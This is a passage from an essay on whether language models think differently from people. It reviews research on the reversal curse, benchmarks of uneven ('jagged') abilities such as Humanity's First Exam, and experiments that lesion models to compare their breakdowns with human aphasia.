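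The human evidence in that comparison is weaker than it looked. Chartier and Fagot (2022), in *Associative symmetry*, surveyed 37 studies of people and judged that only three demonstrated the ability to reverse learned pairings. Only one of those, with five participants, suggested that people do this spontaneously. Many of the other studies had accidentally trained the backward pairing or shown both items at once. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* summarizes a later experiment that tried to avoid these flaws and lists its result as strongly positive, so the question is still open.

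Monkeys, like GPT-3, fail to reverse associations, but they don't learn by predicting text, and their brains are far more like ours than like a language model. So this failure doesn't seem enough to make something a different kind of learner from us. Learners seem to have or lack the ability to reverse for several different reasons.

### Changing the training

Several changes to the training greatly reduce the reversal curse, which counts against treating it as the mark of a different cognitive kind.

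The simplest remedy is to change the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, explain that the problem persists even with trillions of words of ordinary text because most things come up rarely, and a rarely mentioned fact may appear in only one order. They therefore trained models on each text forward and backward, keeping chosen phrases, such as names, intact. The sentence about Daphne Barrington would also appear as "*A Journey Through Time* directed Daphne Barrington". For the same amount of computing, these models did far better on reversed questions than models with ordinary training.

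*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which models became almost equally accurate in both directions once the training data included both orders. It concludes that the models understood what an inverse relation means and that the order of the text caused the failure.

Lampinen and colleagues used a model's skill with prompts to improve its fine-tuning. They had a model rephrase and reverse each training sentence and draw conclusions from the documents as a whole, then added the results to the training data. On the invented celebrities, fine-tuning then worked about as well as putting the documents in the prompt. Han and McClelland's rankers did something similar when they worked out the consequences of the statements while learning and remembered the result. The rankers did this without being asked, whereas Lampinen and colleagues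 had to arrange it for the model, though a developer could make it a routine part of training.

Another option is to keep the training text and change what the model has to predict. The fine-tuning method in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) raised a Llama model's accuracy on one reversal task by about 70 percentage points. Diffusion language models, which fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right, are also less affected by the reversal curse.

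Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested which part of such training lets models answer reversed questions. They trained Google's Gemma 3 on a copy of each sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the full sentence. If the blank hides "Daphne Barrington", the model reads about the film before it has to produce the name, so the missing *P*(*A* | *B*) becomes part of the training. Gemma then answered 45.0% of the reversed celebrity questions correctly. BERT, an older model that uses the words on both sides of a blank, got 86.4%. When the researchers never blanked out the names that the reversed questions asked for, both models scored 0%. This strongly supports the explanation based on the loss, since the models learned to produce the names only when the training required it.

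### One fact or two?

A model that answers in both directions might still not store a fact as people do. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal activity of their improved models on a fact and on its reverse. If the models had a single representation of the fact, the two patterns of activity should have been close together, but they were far apart. A simple classifier also couldn't reliably distinguish the change in activity between a fact and its reverse from the change between that fact and certain other facts. The models seemed to have stored the fact and its reverse separately, as if they had learned that Tom's wife is Mary and, independently, that Mary's husband is Tom.

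This looks like a real difference from Kahana's students, who seemed to store each pair as a unit. But Coda-Forno and colleagues measured internal activity, whereas Kahana measured only behavior. Coda-Forno and colleagues averaged the distances over 20 facts, and they acknowledge that they could have missed a more complex connection between the entries. People also seem to form separate links between related words. A fairer comparison would use Kahana's method to check whether the facts a model can recall in one direction are the same ones it can recall in the other.

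Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, offer a deeper explanation for the separate entries. The binding problem is the question of how a brain or a neural network combines information from different places into a single thing. When a language model reads the name "Mary Stone", it forms a representation of her in its early layers. When it is about to write her name, it forms another in its late layers. Wang and Sun suggest that the two are poorly connected. Training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" would then link reading about Tom to writing about Mary, but not reading about Mary to writing about Tom.

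They tested this by replacing names with codes. Each person and relation in an artificial world had its own fixed code, so a person was the same item whether the network read it or predicted it. An ordinary network of the type used for language models then learned to reverse new facts. They scored it by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer among its guesses, so always ranking the correct answer first would score 1. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. When people had two-part names instead of codes, the same type of network got 0% right.

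Names also cause a second problem, because training on one person can disturb what the network represents about another. Suppose that *a* and *b* represent two people, and that the network builds them from the patterns of neuron activity *α* and *β*. One training step of size *η* changes *a* by

Δ*a* = −*η*‖*α*‖² ∂*L*/∂*a* − *η*(*α* · *β*) ∂*L*/∂*b*

where *L* is the loss. The first term is the change that *a* needs. The second is a change meant for *b*, which affects *a* to the extent that the two patterns overlap, as they may when two people have similar names.

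Wang and Sun largely overcame both problems with a network that predicts the next concept instead of the next name and has a memory layer to keep its representations of different people separate. But they had to build in the position of each concept, and they say the underlying problem is far from solved. If they are right, the curse reflects a weakness in how current language models form concepts, a deeper problem than the order of words in the training text. It would still be a difference between neural network designs, because one of their networks had the weakness and another mostly did not.

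### Recall in newer models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, for the reversal curse, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks where Oasis first played, and a reverse question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk. To separate poor recall from missing knowledge, they compared a model's answers to direct and reverse questions only for facts it could supply when shown the passage leading up to them.

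Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any model. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. They compare this to having a name on the tip of one's tongue.

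The multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. A model given "Oasis" as an option can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the direction it learned, so it doesn't need a backward link. Reasoning might help in the same way, by letting the model list several bands and check each one. People also search for forgotten names this way, so the failure looks fairly human under either explanation.

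The small gap doesn't show that newer models learn differently from GPT-3, because Wikipedia's facts also appear elsewhere on the web, often in the other order, and Calderon and colleagues could not control what the models had read. The newest models they tested are also about a year old. Still, GPT-5's gap was far from the total failure that Berglund and colleagues found with isolated facts. Kahana reports that when studies of word pairs found a difference between forward and backward recall in people, it was typically less than 10%. GPT-5's 9-point gap without reasoning would fall within that range, though recalling Wikipedia facts is a very different task from recalling word pairs.

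## Do failures on easy tasks show a missing ability?

GPT-5 sometimes couldn't recall a fact until it had time to reason, so the fact was not missing. The mistakes that make AI look strangest, on tasks that almost anyone can do, may also not show a missing ability. People who can do research mathematics can also count coffee mugs, so a model that can do only the first is much more unusual than one that can count but sometimes makes mistakes.

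The best AI systems of late 2026 are very good at research. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he made with Claude. A month earlier, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations right. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day.

The failures can be absurd. Metz describes one from a few months after AI systems solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The software engineer Anuradha Weeraman told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. But an anecdote can't show how often such failures happen, or whether the same chatbot would make the mistake again.

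### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed Humanity's First Exam to measure this. Its 544 elementary questions form 136 families of four, each with one seed question and three variations. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 questions with pictures and 228 with only text.

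Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models four tries at each question and scored them in two ways. The lenient score, pass@4, requires at least one right answer in the four tries, while the strict score, pass⁴, requires all four to be right. To pass a whole family of four questions on the strict score, a model has to give 16 right answers.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right and passed every family on the lenient score, but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives some individual strict scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%, and the weakest model 18.6%.

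Strict scoring makes a low error rate look high, because one wrong answer out of 16 fails the whole family. Astra got 97.8% of single answers right. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have passed about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). It passed far more than that, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few families. Both of its scores are consistent with a model that made no mistakes in 92% of the families and got about 29% of the answers wrong in the rest.

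The exam can't show how often AI fails on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose seed questions that were difficult for AI. Five models from earlier in 2026 each answered every candidate question four times, and the researchers kept only questions with at least one wrong answer. Even if each answer had only a 5% chance of being wrong, a question would pass this filter 64% of the time. The researchers also required "Shock Value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd for an otherwise capable model. Anyone who collected questions that are easy for AI but that people get wrong could make people look equally odd.

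The exam also doesn't clearly show a human-AI dissociation, which would require people to do better than AI on the easy questions. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters got every seed question right, but the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt. The top five models all scored higher than that.

The comparison is rough because the raters' figure is for the seed questions, while the models' scores cover the whole exam. People may also make a different kind of mistake. Someone who miscounts the mugs through carelessness will probably get the number right on a second look, and could then count the mugs in three similar pictures. To find out whether people are more reliable than AI, researchers would need to give people the same repeated questions and score their answers just as strictly.

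### Lost knowledge and blocked access

Neuropsychologists have long had to interpret patients who fail at a task one day and manage it the next. In 1979 Warrington and Shallice proposed that a patient might fail to understand a word either because the stored knowledge of it is gone or because the knowledge survives but is hard to reach. A patient who has lost the knowledge should fail on the same words every time, and hints should not help. If the knowledge is only hard to reach, the patient should fail on different words on different occasions, and hints should help. Their patient A.R. had great trouble reading words aloud, but a spoken hint about a word's meaning often helped him to read it.

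Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza objected in 1993 that these signs did not follow from any worked-out theory of how the mind stores or retrieves knowledge. A partly damaged store might produce the right answer only sometimes, while a blocked route might cut off the same words every time. Some patients also showed a mix of the signs.

By analogy, the exam results look like impaired access. If an ability were missing altogether, one would expect the top five models to fail at least one family every time, and they didn't. But the lenient score is weak evidence that an ability is intact, because a model can get it by guessing. A model that could only narrow the number of mugs to two possibilities, and picked one at random, would be right at least once in four tries 94% of the time.

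Rapp and Caramazza's objection applies here too. Astra's errors seem to have been concentrated in a few families, which suggests that something specific was missing, but it was usually right even within those families. A partly learned ability would produce this pattern without the model having lost the ability or been blocked from using it.

Language models also have a source of inconsistency that patients lack. A model usually picks each word partly at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so it might answer the same question correctly only 71% of the time. Developers can turn this randomness off, and the model will then give nearly the same answer every time. If that answer is wrong, a failure that had looked like blocked access would now look like lost knowledge, although the model's weights had not changed.

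Whether help improves a model's performance may be a better guide. Kelly and colleagues found that one kind of help, extra time to reason, improved the models' answers far more on text and symbols than on pictures. So a model that fails a question in words may often have what it needs to answer correctly, while one that fails on a picture may lack something that reasoning can't supply.

These results weaken the argument from mathematics and mugs that AI is a different kind of cognition. It depends on an AI system having one ability without the other, but the best models have both, although one is less reliable than it should be.

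### An index of jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a model is. They first compare the model with people on each task. If *x* is the model's score, *μ* is the human average and *σ* is the standard deviation of human scores, a measure of how widely they vary, then

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

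A *z* of +1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. To keep a few enormous scores from dominating the result, they cut *z* off at a limit such as +3 or −3. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the model's own *z* scores over *N* tasks, where *z̄* is their average:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*zᵢ* − *z̄*)² ]

A model that was equally far above the human average on every task, or equally far below it, would have an index of zero. "Smooth" therefore means that a model's scores follow the same pattern across tasks as the human average, whatever their overall level.

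The worked example compares two Google models on two tests. The mathematics test is the AIME, a 15-question competition for strong American school students. The visual reasoning test is ARC-AGI-1, in which the test-taker works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Human scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 questions on the AIME and 22.8 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1.

| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | *z*, mathematics | *z*, visual reasoning | *J* |
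| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 41% | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 75% | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two *z* scores. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved much more in visual reasoning than in mathematics.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the average person on one task and worse on the other, which is a human-AI dissociation if the human average counts as the second case. One generation later, Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human average on both tasks, so the dissociation disappeared. That change would be hard to explain if the dissociation had shown that Gemini had a different kind of mind, because a developer is unlikely to have replaced one kind of mind with another by releasing the next version of the same product.

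The zero in the human row is for the average person, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that individual people are jagged too. If we assume that scores on both tests follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, about 0.3% of people would have a gap as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and about 7% would have one as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's. With no correlation, the figures would be about 3% and 20%. By this estimate, the older model's gap would be very unusual in a person, but the newer model's would not.

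### One scale or several?

The raw scores also meet Dunn and Kirsner's condition for a reversed association, in which scores on two tasks rise together between some cases and move in opposite directions between others. Both scores rise from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher than the human average on the mathematics test (13.20 versus 6.24) and lower on the visual test (41% versus 64.2%). If each test depends on its underlying processes in the same way in people and in models, the three cases must differ in more than one underlying quantity.

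Gemini 3 Pro does better than the average person on both tests, so those two alone could be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. The older model still can't be placed on that scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to the linear model therefore doesn't depend on today's systems having any obvious weakness.

However, two tests is a very small number, and the "human average" doesn't describe any actual group of people. The mathematics figure comes from AIME competitors, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the visual figure comes from a broader group of adults.

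The reversed association would probably still appear in a better comparison. Ordinary adults would do worse than the competitors at mathematics, and the competitors would probably do at least as well as ordinary adults on the grids. Either group would still be behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at mathematics and ahead of it on the grids. It is less certain that the crossover has disappeared with Gemini 3 Pro, because students who qualify for the AIME might well score above 75% on the grids. They would then still beat the model at visual reasoning while losing to it at mathematics.

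The choice of comparison group also affects the index. If the models were compared with ordinary adults, both would probably reach the limit of +3 in mathematics, and their indices would be about 2.01 and 1.26. Jaggedness would still have fallen, but the newer model would look considerably more jagged than it does in the published example.

People see the grids as colours, while developers usually give them to language models as rows of numbers. A low score might therefore reflect the awkward format as well as weak visual reasoning.

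### A profile that AI systems share

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compared six systems from Google and OpenAI. They wanted to measure the abilities behind the scores. Knowing that an athlete can jump two metres, for example, is more useful than knowing that she cleared 85% of her jumps.

They collected 19,535 questions from existing tests and had two AI models rate how much of each ability every question demands. After merging abilities that the same questions tend to require, they had eight. They then estimated each system's abilities from the questions it got right. If *c* is a system's level of one ability and *D* is the demand for it, the margin is

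*m* = *c* − *D*

and the chance of success depends on

*s* = *α* − log[ (1/*K*) Σ *e*^(−*mₖ*) ]

where *K* is the number of abilities the question requires and *α* is a constant. This formula gives the weakest ability extra influence. With margins of 3 and −1, the ordinary average is 1, but the formula gives −0.33 (leaving out *α*), so strength in one ability doesn't make up for weakness in the other. It also explains how a system can fail a question that people find easy. The question may demand little overall but depend on the one ability that the system has least of.

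All six systems had similarly shaped profiles at different levels. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, reasoning about actions and objects, and object permanence (the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight). Levels varied much more between abilities than between systems. For example, the average level was 5.59 for factual knowledge and 0.29 for object permanence, while the systems' overall averages ranged from about 2.6 to 3.7.

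A cognitive kind would produce this sort of regularity, which also fits Han and colleagues' finding that different models divide up their neurons in similar ways. But Prunty and colleagues did not measure people, so people could have the same profile.

The apparent weakness at object permanence could even come from the measuring scale. Almost every adult's weight in pounds is a larger number than their height in feet, but only because of the units. Prunty and colleagues say that a demand of level 4 for one ability may not be equivalent to level 4 for another. If the scale for object permanence is stricter than the scale for factual knowledge, any test-taker will look weak at object permanence. The raw scores differ much less than the estimated abilities do. On average, the systems correctly answered 45.8% of the questions involving object permanence and between 56% and 65% of the questions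 involving each of the other abilities.

The similarities and differences between systems are safer to interpret, because the same scale applied to all six. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning and no other system scored more than 2.37, although the systems' factual knowledge was fairly similar. A profile that changes in some abilities but not others as models improve is more like a stage of development than a fixed mark of a different kind of cognition, though the systems' weakest abilities stayed weak.

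### Where the unevenness comes from

The usual explanation of AI's strength in mathematics and programming is that developers can check the answers automatically. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts thousands of problems and learns which methods work. Metz explains that this training is effective when an answer is clearly right or wrong, but less so for creative writing or philosophy. Morris and colleagues suggest that it may also make models more jagged by pushing them toward specific goals.

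This explains the peaks better than the troughs. The number of mugs without steam is as easy to check as the answer to an AIME problem, so nothing about the task prevents a developer from training a model on it. Developers have presumably put much more effort into mathematics and code. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, give a mathematical account of what uneven effort would do. If *C* is a measure of some ability, *L* is the loss that training tries to reduce and *η* is the size of a training step, then one step changes the ability by approximately

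Δ*C* ≈ −*η* ∇*C* · ∇*L*

The gradient ∇ of a quantity is the direction of weight change that increases it fastest. Training improves an ability when the weight changes that reduce the loss also strengthen that ability. If the direction that reduces the loss is unrelated to the direction that strengthens the ability, the ability hardly changes, however long training lasts. The reversal curse is an extreme example.

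Shu and Wei also argue that when the total amount of training is fixed, training one ability leaves less for others, unless the abilities share parts and improve together. They predict that adding a training goal for a neglected ability will revive it. They don't test this, but Coda-Forno and colleagues found this result when they changed the training so that models had to produce the names.

Missing data is another likely cause. Metz points out that the internet records what people do in the digital world but contains comparatively little about the physical one. People rarely write down that you can't leave a car at a repair shop if you walk there. This resembles Mineault and colleagues' idea of cognitive dark matter, except that the data lacks ordinary experience rather than the thinking behind people's work.

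On Humanity's First Exam, models seem to fail mainly because they misperceive pictures, which accounts for 73% of all wrong answers. In Rojas's breakdown, the model misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Only 58% of the questions include pictures, so the models must have gone wrong at least about twice as often on those as on text-only questions.

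A model that counts well could still miscount the steaming mugs in a photograph, just as a mathematician with cataracts might. If its picture-processing stage loses the information about which mugs are steaming, more reasoning can't recover it. This would explain why extra reasoning did so little for pictures. Researchers could test the idea by describing each mug in words and asking the same question. If the model then always counted correctly, its problem would be poor vision, and its odd profile would be very little evidence of how it thinks.

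A model that sees poorly may also see differently from people. The classifiers in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments seemed to rely on patterns that people can't see, and a frontier model might miscount mugs because it divides a picture up differently than we do. Evidence for that would have to come from the particular mistakes it makes, since low scores on picture tasks could also result from a weaker version of human vision.

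All of these causes concern the models' training data or how well the models perceive images. They suggest that jaggedness comes from unusual training and poor image perception, which is compatible with a different kind of cognition but is not evidence for it.

### Is the unevenness shrinking?

Metz writes that newer systems have overcome many of the failings that people such as Karpathy noticed up to early 2025, and quotes the economist Alex Imas as saying that "the valleys in the technology are closing". Morris and colleagues' example also suggests this, as do the gains in planning that Prunty and colleagues found in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

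The economist Joshua Gans offers a reason to expect surprising failures to continue anyway. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares what an AI system knows to the pylons of a bridge. The system answers well near a pylon and less reliably in the middle of a span. Suppose that half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long ones. The span underfoot at a typical moment is therefore

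0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

so users meet a system's weaknesses more often than its average quality suggests. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Every part of the bridge is now safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on spans four times as long as the others.

In Gans's model, the answer depends on how one measures unevenness. The difference between the long and short spans has halved, from 6 metres to 3, but the ratio between them is still four to one. Imas could therefore be right that the valleys are closing, even though users keep finding odd failures. However, the model assumes that new knowledge arrives evenly across the bridge. Developers can also look for the longest spans and put pylons there, which would reduce the ratio too.

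Morris and colleagues' index measures differences rather than ratios, and it can also misrepresent progress. Once a model scores more than three standard deviations above people on every task, the limit on *z* scores makes them all equal and the index drops to zero, even if some of the model's abilities are still far ahead of others. The tests also have maximum scores, and Gemini 3 Pro is less than one question short of the maximum on the AIME, so almost any further improvement would have to come in visual reasoning. Part of any fall in the index may therefore occur because the tests have become too easy.

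Researchers also keep replacing the tests. In March 2026, when Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the human average on ARC-AGI-1, the AI researcher François Chollet released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions. Metz reports that ordinary people could solve all of them and that the leading AI systems mastered none. DeepMind is running a public competition until December 15 to collect everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and the winning entries are likely to shape later versions of Humanity's First Exam. Collecting failures is a sensible way to find faults that need fixing, but a test that researchers keep refilling with the newest failures will always show weaknesses, however rare such failures become. To measure whether AI is becoming less jagged, researchers would have to choose a broad set of tasks without looking at how AI does on them, and give the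 same set to people and to each new model.

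## Do damaged language models break down as damaged brains do?

A fixed set of tasks would show how a model's strengths and weaknesses change, but not how its abilities depend on each other inside it. Neuropsychologists study these dependencies in people with brain damage, and researchers have begun to study them in language models by deliberately damaging the models. Most of this work compares the models with people who have aphasia.

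Disabling parts of a language model is the closest AI research has come to the method behind the studies of H.M. and K.F., and in some ways it improves on that method. Neuropsychologists rarely have a patient's test scores from before the injury, and they can't choose where the injury falls or repeat it. A researcher with access to a model's weights can test the intact model, disable the parts she chooses, restore them and repeat the process thousands of times.

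The method's assumptions are also safer in language models. Two copies of one model share an architecture, so universality holds between them. Disabling a part adds nothing to the network, and the rest stays unchanged unless someone retrains it, so subtractivity holds too. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) froze the damaged parts of a model and trained the intact parts on everyday conversations, and the model regained some of the language ability it had lost. Researchers can leave out this retraining, but they cannot prevent a patient's brain from adapting over three decades, as S.A.'s may have done.

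### How to make a model lesion

A language model is made of layers, each with two main parts. Attention, which is divided among units called heads, brings in information from earlier words. The feed-forward part then processes the information gathered at each word. Some models have many feed-forward networks in each layer, called experts, and use only a few for each word.

Researchers lesion a model by setting the output of chosen attention heads, feed-forward units or experts to zero, deleting some of its weights, or scrambling the weights with random numbers. They then give the damaged model a version of a clinical test. The Western Aphasia Battery, for example, combines scores for speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into a total from 0 to 100, and a total below 93.8 counts as aphasia.

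Clinicians distinguish several types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in broken grammar, but understand relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

### Looking for the two aphasias in a model

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared two related models. OLMo has ordinary feed-forward networks, while each of OLMoE's 16 layers has 64 experts, of which it uses eight at a time. To find the parts most relevant to each type of aphasia, they fine-tuned the models on the speech of patients with that type, taken from a database called AphasiaBank. They then gave each part *u* the score

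score(*u*) = Σ |*g* × *θ*|

where *θ* is one of the part's weights, *g* is how strongly training pushes on that weight, and the sum covers all the part's weights and every training step. Finally, they returned to the original models and damaged the parts with the highest scores, up to 2% of the total.

The models' scores on the Western Aphasia Battery fell as the lesions grew, and fell further than after random lesions of the same size. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions ended up doing about equal harm. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions did more harm, and the gap was widest at a lesion size of around 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a mixture-of-experts model separates the two aphasias more clearly. In response to "How are you today?", OLMoE with a Broca lesion produced only "Yes", and OLMo with a Wernicke lesion produced "You are not an AI model."

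The random lesions are a good control, and they show that the effect depends on which parts are damaged. But the combined score measures how severe an aphasia is, not its type, so different scores don't show that two lesions caused different kinds of harm. The threshold for aphasia also means little here, because the intact models scored only 94.0 to 94.8. Wang and colleagues trained a separate program to tell Broca-like from Wernicke-like text, and it identified the intended type 80% to 95% of the time. But they used it on the models fine-tuned on patients' speech, not on the lesioned ones. The evidence that the lesions caused two different aphasias is therefore mostly a few sample answers.

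### The same symptoms in different combinations

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, compared individual symptoms instead of overall scores. They used five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about a billion weights. Each lesion deleted between 25% and 100% of the weights in one component of one layer. They made 2,528 different lesions and collected 112,426 answers to prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a test designed for systems that only write. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked these answers for symptoms of aphasia, along with 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, 1,000 of them from healthy people.

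All the symptoms they looked for appeared in the models, but at very different rates.

| Symptom | Human texts | Model texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repeating in a loop | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The lower figures for the models are weak evidence by themselves, since many of the lesions had hardly any effect. The mixture of symptoms is more informative. People with aphasia often lose words and meaning, while damaged models mostly produce repetitive or off-topic text. Some of the repetition occurs because the researchers set the models to always choose the most probable next word, which encourages loops.

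Clinicians recognize a type of aphasia by the symptoms that occur together, so Roll and colleagues also looked at pairs of symptoms in 306 human texts and 255 model texts that speech-language pathologists had labelled. In the human texts, 33 pairs had a correlation above 0.2, compared with three in the model texts. Fifty of the human texts fitted the description of a classic type of aphasia, but none of the model texts did. Part of this gap follows from the first result, because a symptom that almost never occurs can't reliably accompany another.

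The symptoms did, however, depend on which part of the model was damaged. Damage to attention caused relatively more problems with fluency and the form of words, while damage to the feed-forward networks led to more text that was vague, formulaic or off-topic. Lesions in early layers were the most likely to disrupt grammar and meaning. Different model families had similar symptom profiles, with similarity scores between 0.91 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical.

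Roll and colleagues conclude that the symptoms of human aphasia reflect the organization of the human brain rather than the structure of language. If the structure of language determined the symptoms, any system that had learned language should fail in much the same way. This is a good argument that human aphasias are not inevitable, but it is weaker evidence that brain organization in particular explains them. The models also learned differently from people, and they produced text without the time pressure of speech, in which a person has to find the next word in a fraction of a second.

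The models were also very small by current standards. Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms when they damaged a single layer of a model with seven billion weights, and had to damage several layers at once to produce clear ones. Larger models might therefore break down differently.

### A lesion that fits one story

Researchers can also search directly for lesions that cause human types of aphasia in a model. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), 11 models told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, as patients do for AphasiaBank. A classifier trained on patients' transcripts then classified the results. It could also label a text a "model scramble", which is gibberish of a kind that machines produce but patients don't. Without this category, the classifier could mislabel any broken output as aphasia.

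To find a Broca lesion, the researchers disabled each attention head on its own and ranked the heads by how Broca-like the model's story became. They disabled heads in that order until the classifier gave Broca's aphasia a probability above 50%, then restored every head they could without losing the effect. They used the same search for Wernicke's aphasia and for aphasia of any type. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases and produced scrambles in the rest. With 101 heads disabled, one Llama model still answered that it knew the story, but wrote "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

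In 13 cases, the search found both a Broca lesion and a Wernicke lesion for the same model and task. These pairs had 517 heads in common, three times as many as expected by chance. When losing a head made a story more Broca-like, it usually made the story more Wernicke-like too. These results count against the idea that each type of aphasia has its own set of heads. They don't rule out two distinct deficits, since Plaut's network showed opposite deficits even though all its connections processed both kinds of word.

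The researchers' test on new prompts is stronger evidence against the similarity to aphasia. A person with Broca's aphasia has it whatever the topic, but the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. Nearly all the lesions made the models' language worse in general. The search had evidently found ways to make one particular story look Broca-like or Wernicke-like, just as anyone who examines thousands of damaged networks will eventually find one with the desired pattern.

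The researchers had more success without any lesion. They calculated

*v* = average activity for patients' speech − average activity for healthy speech

from the model's internal activity as it read transcripts, and then added a multiple of *v* to the activity of the intact model while it wrote. This is called steering. The classifier found the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts. The models can therefore represent what each type of aphasic speech is like, but a model that writes this way with all its parts working is more like an actor than a patient.

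### Matching individual patients

Several studies by an overlapping group at the University of South Carolina use LLaVA, the model that names pictures. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, damaged it by changing each affected weight *w* to

*w*′ = *w*(1 + *ε*)

where *ε* is random noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2. This is severe damage, since it reverses the sign of about 18% to 31% of the affected weights. The researchers varied the layer, the share of units affected and the strength of the noise, which gave 4,000 combinations, and ran each one 50 times.

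They compared the results with those of 278 patients, counting correct answers and six kinds of error. For 97.8% of the patients, at least one damaged model matched six or more of these seven counts to within the amount that a patient's own scores vary between tests.

But the search had 200,000 chances to match each patient. In a fairer comparison with only five chances per patient, Yang and colleagues found that real damaged models matched 34.9% of patients, while artificial profiles, which combined counts from different damaged models at random, matched 25.8%. So the models' errors combine in a somewhat human way, but much of the 97.8% probably comes from the size of the search.

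Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, tried to connect a model's errors to places in the brain. They used data from about 200 stroke patients to work out formulas that estimate the damage in each of 24 brain regions from a patient's errors. They then entered LLaVA's errors into the formulas, which gave an imaginary brain lesion for each damaged version of the model. They compared each imaginary lesion with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar to that version's.

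The imaginary lesion resembled those patients' lesions more than randomly chosen patients' lesions in 67% of cases for picture naming and 68.3% for sentence completion, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The average advantage was small, with the correlation higher by 0.013 for picture naming and 0.071 for sentence completion. As in people, errors of meaning and errors of sound were linked to different pathways in the brain.

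Fridriksson and colleagues warn that the division into pathways may come from the patients on whom they based the formulas. Their main result may have the same problem, because the formulas receive only a list of error rates. Given a random list, the formulas would still return the sort of damage that patients with similar errors tend to have. To rule this out, the researchers would have to enter random lists and show that LLaVA's errors do better. Until then, the study shows that LLaVA can make errors in roughly human proportions, but not that any layer corresponds to a region of the brain. Two of the researchers have ownership interests in companies that hold patents on the method.

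### A part the model never had

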